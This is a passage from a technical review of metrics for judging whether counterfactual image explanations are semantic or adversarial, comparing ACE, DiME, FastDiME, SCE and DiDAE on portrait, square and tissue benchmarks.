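The typical portrait flips both classifiers, so it can't show how they differ. It contains no adversarial noise, looks real, and would also flip a third classifier. Bender and colleagues count the flips that a second classifier confirms, and they acknowledge that an explainer could get a perfect score on this measure just by returning a prototype of the target class.

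A milder case appears in a comparison of DiDAE with an older diffusion autoencoder, which moves every image straight across the decision boundary in one direction per classifier. On the blond-hair task, where most of the blond people in the training set are women, this changes hair colour, sex and make-up together. About 95% of the older model's flips also worked on a separately trained imitation of the classifier, compared with 83% for DiDAE. But when used for repair, the older model's edits removed only 5% of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 35.5% for DiDAE and 23.4% for SCE. One likely reason is that the repair discards any edit that changes hair colour, as the older model's edits always do.

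The natural reply to the objection is to change one component at a time, as in the second and third rows of the table. Each of those edits flips only one of the two classifiers, so the pattern of flips identifies the feature. Verification also checks that the named component changed.

This solves only part of the problem, because the check covers just the component that was supposed to change. The track edits passed even though many rearranged the whole scene, and any of the other changes might have caused the flip. A stricter check would also require the other coefficients to stay roughly the same.

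In most of the repair experiments, Bender and colleagues also judged the edits with a second classifier, trained without the shortcut. An edit that makes both classifiers change their prediction has probably changed the class itself, while one that affects only the classifier under study has probably exposed a shortcut. Outside an experiment, a classifier known to be free of the shortcut is rarely available, which is why a person had to judge the railway tracks.

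## Testing whether an edit is semantic or adversarial

Researchers usually judge a counterfactual method by how often its edits flip the classifier's prediction, how little they change the image and how realistic the results look. An adversarial example can score well on all three because it flips the prediction with changes so small that the image still looks like an ordinary photograph.

In the running example, the target classifier's score is u + 3v, and the unsmiling portrait starts with a score of −1. Each edit in the table raises the score by 1, just enough to flip the classifier's answer.

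| Edit (smile, speckle) | Flips the target classifier? | Pixel length | Fréchet distance | Flips a second classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest (0.1, 0.3) | Yes | 0.32 | 0.01 | No |
| Mixed (0.4, 0.2) | Yes | 0.45 | 0.16 | No |
| Full smile (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The Fréchet column gives the distance between a set of unsmiling portraits and their edited copies. The calculation assumes that every portrait gets the same edit and that the network behind the measure responds to smiles but not to speckle. The second classifier weights smiles as the target classifier does but has a different leftover speckle, so the target classifier's speckle doesn't affect it. Both distances rank the shortest edit best, and only the second classifier distinguishes the full smile from the other edits.

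### Realism and similarity scores

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes two sets of images through a standard network and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Papers on counterfactual images have often compared photographs with their own edited copies. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that untouched pixels then dominate the result, so they introduced sFID, a corrected version of FID that compares edits of one half of the photographs with the other half. For age edits on the larger portraits, ACE with the ℓ2 distance beat DiME on FID (16.4 against 18.7) but was slightly worse on sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

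The split stops a method from scoring well just because its edits are compared with the photographs they were made from. But adding an invisible pattern to a real photograph leaves it about as realistic as the photographs in the other half, so sFID doesn't expose the pattern. Augustin and colleagues used a stricter test for DVCE. They compared edits with real photographs of the target classes, and an invisibly edited photograph doesn't look like its target class.

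Scores for the same method also vary between papers. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reran ACE on smiles in the larger portraits and got an sFID of 38.2 and a flip rate of 77.5%. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported an sFID of about 20 to 22 and a flip rate of at least 95%.

Similarity scores have the same weakness as pixel distance. Jeanneret and colleagues compared originals and edits using the features of SimSiam, a network trained without labels. For smiles, the unfinished result of ACE's search scored higher (0.993) than the finished image (0.988), although the finishing stage is partly meant to remove artefacts. They also report COUT, which measures how the target classifier's probabilities change as the original gradually turns into the edit. COUT uses only that classifier, so both speckle and a smile can raise it.

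### Testing the scores on digits and faces

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) examines what such scores measure by applying them to three methods that produce visibly different edits. Wachter's gradient search made tiny, adversarial-looking changes. A search guided by typical members of the target class made larger changes that mostly looked no better. An invertible network, which both classifies and generates images, made the largest and most realistic changes. The results show whether a score can detect a bad edit, but not which method is best, because the invertible network explains its own decisions while the other two methods explain an ordinary classifier.

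Each cell gives the result for handwritten digits, then for adding or removing make-up on faces.

| Score | Wachter's search | Prototype search | Invertible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change (lower is better) | 16.1, 147 | 42.8, 344 | 99.2, 684 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.88, 1.03 |
| IM2, times 100 (lower is better) | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 50.2, 206 | 308, 484 | 90.7, 98.4 |
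| Oracle score (higher is better) | 73.4%, 82.8% | 37.7%, 32.8% | 93.1%, 89.9% |

The size of the change is the sum of its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and Wachter's search scores better on this measure on both datasets. IM1 is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class divided by that of one trained on the original class. IM2 is the difference between the reconstructions from the target-class autoencoder and from one trained on all classes, divided by the sum of the image's pixel values.

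Both scores ranked the invertible network best on digits, but on faces all three methods scored nearly the same, with Wachter's search slightly ahead. IM2 can also mislead on digits, where it gave an almost black image a better score than a readable 8. The Fréchet distance, computed here with a small network's features, wrongly ranked Wachter's search first on digits but ranked the invertible network first on faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both a realism score and a score that uses other classifiers.

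### A second classifier as judge

The oracle score in the table is the share of successful counterfactuals that the target classifier and a separately trained classifier, the oracle, label the same way. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also argues for using oracles to tell counterfactuals from adversarial attacks. For five of the seven classifiers it tested, between 84% and 99% of the edits reached the target class on average, so this flip rate alone could hardly have distinguished the two.

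Bender and colleagues use a different judge. They train a second network to imitate the target classifier, starting from new random weights, and compute the non-adversarial rate:

NA = (edits that flip both the target classifier and the imitation) / (edits that flip the target classifier)

An imitation of the target classifier has an advantage over an oracle when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose an edit adds the photo agency's watermark to a portrait, and the target classifier's prediction changes to "smiling". An oracle trained on portraits without watermarks would still predict "not smiling", so the edit would fail the test even though it reveals the shortcut. A good imitation would also rely on the watermark, so the edit would pass.

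The choice of judge can greatly affect the oracle score. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same digit edits and trained new judges for the new scale. The score for Wachter's search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%, while the invertible network's fell only from 93.1% to 91.9%. Scores for adversarial edits apparently depend much more on the judge than scores for semantic edits do, so it would be worth using several judges.

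Even then, a high score doesn't prove that an edit is semantic. On faces, the oracle also assigned the target class to 82.8% of the successful edits from Wachter's search. The test relies on adversarial changes working on only one network, but many also work on others, as Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four methods in six settings

Bender and colleagues compared ACE, DiME and FastDiME with their own SCE, which searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier. In two of the settings, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to portraits so that it correlated with smiling in the training data. The tissue images also have a shortcut, because all the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Each table cell gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate.

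| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 99.0%, 98.0% | 100%, 91.0% | 100%, 78.0% | 81.0%, 92.6% |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0%, 80.4% | 92.0%, 64.1% | 75.0%, 52.3% | 91.0%, 97.8% |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0%, 55.9% | 88.5%, 12.4% | 57.5%, 14.8% | 94.0%, 100% |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 59.0%, 54.6% | 90.0%, 15.6% | 75.0%, 10.7% | 66.5%, 63.9% |
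| Squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4%, 100% | 31.9%, 28.4% | 24.0%, 36.7% | 100%, 96.1% |
| Tissue (Camelyon17), ResNet-18 | 56.5%, 29.2% | 93.0%, 44.6% | 77.5%, 60.0% | 53.0%, 100% |

DiME flips 88.5% of the ResNet-18's answers on tagged portraits, but only about one in eight of those flips also works on the imitation. So a high flip rate can consist mostly of edits that exploit one network. ACE's non-adversarial rate depends heavily on the task, dropping from 98.0% on plain smiles to 29.2% on tissue.

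The non-adversarial rate leaves out failed attempts, so it should be reported with the flip rate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that flipped both networks. On squares, this share is 3.4% for ACE and 96.1% for SCE, although ACE has the higher non-adversarial rate. On tissue, SCE leads FastDiME by 40 points on the non-adversarial rate but by only about 7 on the share of all attempts. On plain smiles, SCE has the lowest share at 75%, compared with 78% for FastDiME, 91% for DiME and 97% for ACE. Bender and colleagues count SCE as first on the non-adversarial rate in five of the six settings, which is true only if ACE's 100% on squares is excluded.

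In the earlier test of SCE's parts on squares, removing the diffusion model lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without smoothing, only 2% of the answers flipped, too few for the rate to be informative.

When Bender and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 2026 paper on DiDAE, ACE's non-adversarial rate on squares was 58.4%, averaged over four runs, instead of 100%. For blond hair, this time with a strong link to sex in the training data, ACE scored 32.7% and DiME 19.9%. SCE still led the gradient methods, with 93.4% on squares, 96.5% on blond hair and 78.9% on tissue.

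### What a failed transfer means

This test favors SCE because SCE chooses its edits using one imitation of the classifier, and the judge is another imitation. ACE, DiME and FastDiME search on the original classifier and may use details that imitations tend to lose. The more alike the two imitations are, the larger SCE's advantage. Running ACE on the imitation that SCE uses would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

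An edit can also fail the test and still be faithful. The earlier classifier, s = u − 1 + 1.2·sin(20h), has a score that ripples with the tilt of the head, and a tilt of 0.05 standard deviations flips its answer. An imitation that has averaged the ripple away still gives a score of about −1, so the non-adversarial rate counts the tilt as adversarial. The edit is nevertheless faithful, because the original classifier does respond to the tilt and the imitation fails to reproduce that response.

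The opposite error happens with the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues. A network that imitates this classifier can match its predictions closely only by using the same 10,000 weak features. An invisible shift in those features would therefore flip both networks' predictions and get a perfect rate, although a viewer would learn nothing from the image.

Bender and colleagues concede in the later paper that their quality scores can't distinguish a semantic edit from an adversarial one that transfers. They think SCE benefited from this. On the blond-hair task, SCE's non-adversarial rate was 96.5%, even though many of its edits painted masks and textures onto faces, which no longer looked like photographs. The rate is more useful for detecting edits that depend on one network's peculiarities than for confirming that an edit is semantic.

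### Attribute detectors

Attribute detectors, separate networks trained to recognise features such as smiles, beards or lipstick, can show what an edit changed. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of attributes that a detector labels differently after an edit. Researchers treat a low MNAC as good because it suggests a focused edit. But an invisible edit may change no attributes, which gives it the best possible score.

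A more useful test checks whether the intended attribute changed while unrelated ones stayed the same. The Label Variation Score of Hvilshøj and colleagues does this with one detector o_l for each attribute l:

LVS_l = average over images of JS(o_l(x), o_l(x′))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the detector gives the same probabilities before and after the edit and grows with the difference between them. In the make-up task, the invertible network's edits had high scores for make-up, lipstick and attractiveness and low scores for smiling and cheekbones. The prototype search flipped 81% of the target classifier's predictions but had less effect on every attribute, as one would expect from adversarial edits.

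The sparsity score of Bender and colleagues can miss this pattern, because it divides the average change in the other attributes by the largest change in any attribute and subtracts the result from 1. An edit that changes one detector output by 0.01 and no others gets the same perfect score as an edit that changes only that output by 10.

Detectors cover only labelled attributes, so they would probably miss the photo agency's watermark. A detector trained on the same portraits as the classifier may also have learned the same shortcuts.

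### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also build a dataset in which they know what a classifier should have learned. Hvilshøj and colleagues used FakeMNIST, in which handwritten digits have random labels and a few coloured pixels in the top-left corner indicate the label. The invertible network changed only those pixels, while the two gradient methods also altered the digits.

The changes to the digits may have reflected the classifier correctly, even if they are useless to a viewer. The dataset determines only which pixels are informative, and an ordinary classifier may still have leftover weights on the others. Judging an explanation therefore requires measuring both what the classifier responds to and which pixels are informative in the data.

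Bender and colleagues do this by identifying the feature that should dominate the classifier's answers, usually the one that covers more pixels. Their dominant rate is

DR = R_actual / R_true

where R_true is how often this feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier, and R_actual is how often it changes in the counterfactuals. On squares, where the classifier relies on the background, SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. Most edits from ACE, FastDiME and DiME thus missed the feature that mattered.

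On tagged portraits with the ResNet-18, FastDiME had the highest dominant rate (86.6%, against 81.7% for SCE), although only 14.8% of its flips worked on the imitation. This may be because the tag has a known position. If the test attributes a change to the face or the tag by where it falls, an adversarial pattern on the face counts as a change to the face. Knowing a shortcut's location therefore helps check where an edit falls, but not whether the edit is semantic or adversarial.

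### Using the edits to repair the classifier

If counterfactuals reveal a shortcut, they should help to remove it, as in the repair of the freight-car classifier with DiDAE's edits. In most of these experiments, the teacher that picks out the useful edits is another program with access to the truth. The test images don't have the shortcut's link to the class. The repair gain is the share of the errors that disappears:

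gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

If accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, the gain is 60%. Bender and colleagues measured it in the four settings with a known shortcut.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Squares | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
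| Tissue | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

The final measurement uses real labels and doesn't require imitating the classifier, so transferable noise can't raise it directly. Training on adversarial edits with their original labels is a form of adversarial training, so Bender and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue in the later paper that a non-semantic edit teaches the classifier nothing. But learning to ignore speckle shouldn't do much to stop a classifier from relying on a copyright tag, so a large gain is good evidence that the edits exposed the shortcut.

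A small gain is harder to interpret. The method may have produced noise, or it may have flipped too few answers to supply enough training images. The teacher also discards edits that change the true class. If a classifier correctly relies on the mouth, a perfect explainer will change the smile, and the teacher will discard those edits, leaving no images for the repair.

The gain also depends heavily on the experimental set-up. In the 2026 runs on squares, DiME's gain was 69.1% and FastDiME's 66.3%, compared with 9.3% and −3.3% the year before. DiME reached 69.1% although only 8.0% of its attempts produced flips that transferred. ACE's gain averaged 38.8%, with a standard deviation of the same size. The gain depends on the teacher too. For DiDAE's blond-hair edits, replacing a judgement on each image with one judgement for each direction of change lowered the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%. Bender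 and colleagues call the measure coarse and dependent on the teacher, but still give it more weight than their other scores.

### Human and automated judges

In user studies, Boreiko et al. and Augustin et al. asked machine-learning researchers whether edits looked realistic and added meaningful features. People can reject an invisible edit this way, but they can't detect a hidden pattern that accompanies a visible edit, so they might well approve the mixed edit from the first table. Human judgements therefore complement a second classifier but can't replace it.

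Bender and colleagues present their repair test as a simulated human study. They prefer it partly because people may favour explanations that match their expectations over ones that help improve the model. But a simulated teacher with access to the truth can't show whether a person would understand the edit. Their 2026 paper calls for a blinded study in which people judge unselected edits from every method. It also cites user studies of heat maps in which automatic scores barely predicted how useful the explanations were to people.

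*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images, instead of human judges to give marks from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. The paper's method had the highest average on seven of eight tasks, often by a small margin. On smiles in the larger portraits, it scored 8.55 and ACE scored 8.19.

These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Under the instructions, the judge partly assesses whether the changed regions are causally relevant to the class. For the classifier that relies on a watermark, a judge following these instructions would tend to score the edit that adds the watermark below one that adds a smile, even though the watermark edit is more useful for finding the classifier's fault.

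### Trying the explanation on real faces

After looking through ACE's edits for the larger portraits, Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that frowning could change the classifier's output from "young" to "old". They tested this by photographing one person before and after a frown in the same setting, and the output changed as predicted.

Photographing a person who copies the edited expression avoids a problem that affects every test on the edited image itself. The edited image may contain both a frown and an adversarial pattern, but the new photograph reproduces only the frown. If the classifier's answer changes again, the feature that people saw in the explanation has an effect of its own. This test would probably also have exposed the mixed edit of smile and speckle, because a person copying the slight smile would not have copied the speckle.

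Jeanneret and colleagues took the same approach in the earlier test, which involved an unsmiling person's high cheekbones and red make-up. They call high cheekbones a "realistic adversarial feature". Like the watermark, high cheekbones are a visible cue that leads to a wrong answer.

The evidence is very limited. The frown test involved only one person. Jeanneret and colleagues chose their hypotheses after browsing the edits, and they did not report how often such hypotheses fail. The cheekbone test could not compare the same person before and after a change, and the classifier may have misclassified that face for some other reason. The make-up test has a before-and-after comparison, but it shows only a rise in confidence. Researchers could photograph many people with neutral faces, frowns and other expressions, such as raised eyebrows, and count how often each expression changes the classifier's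 answer.
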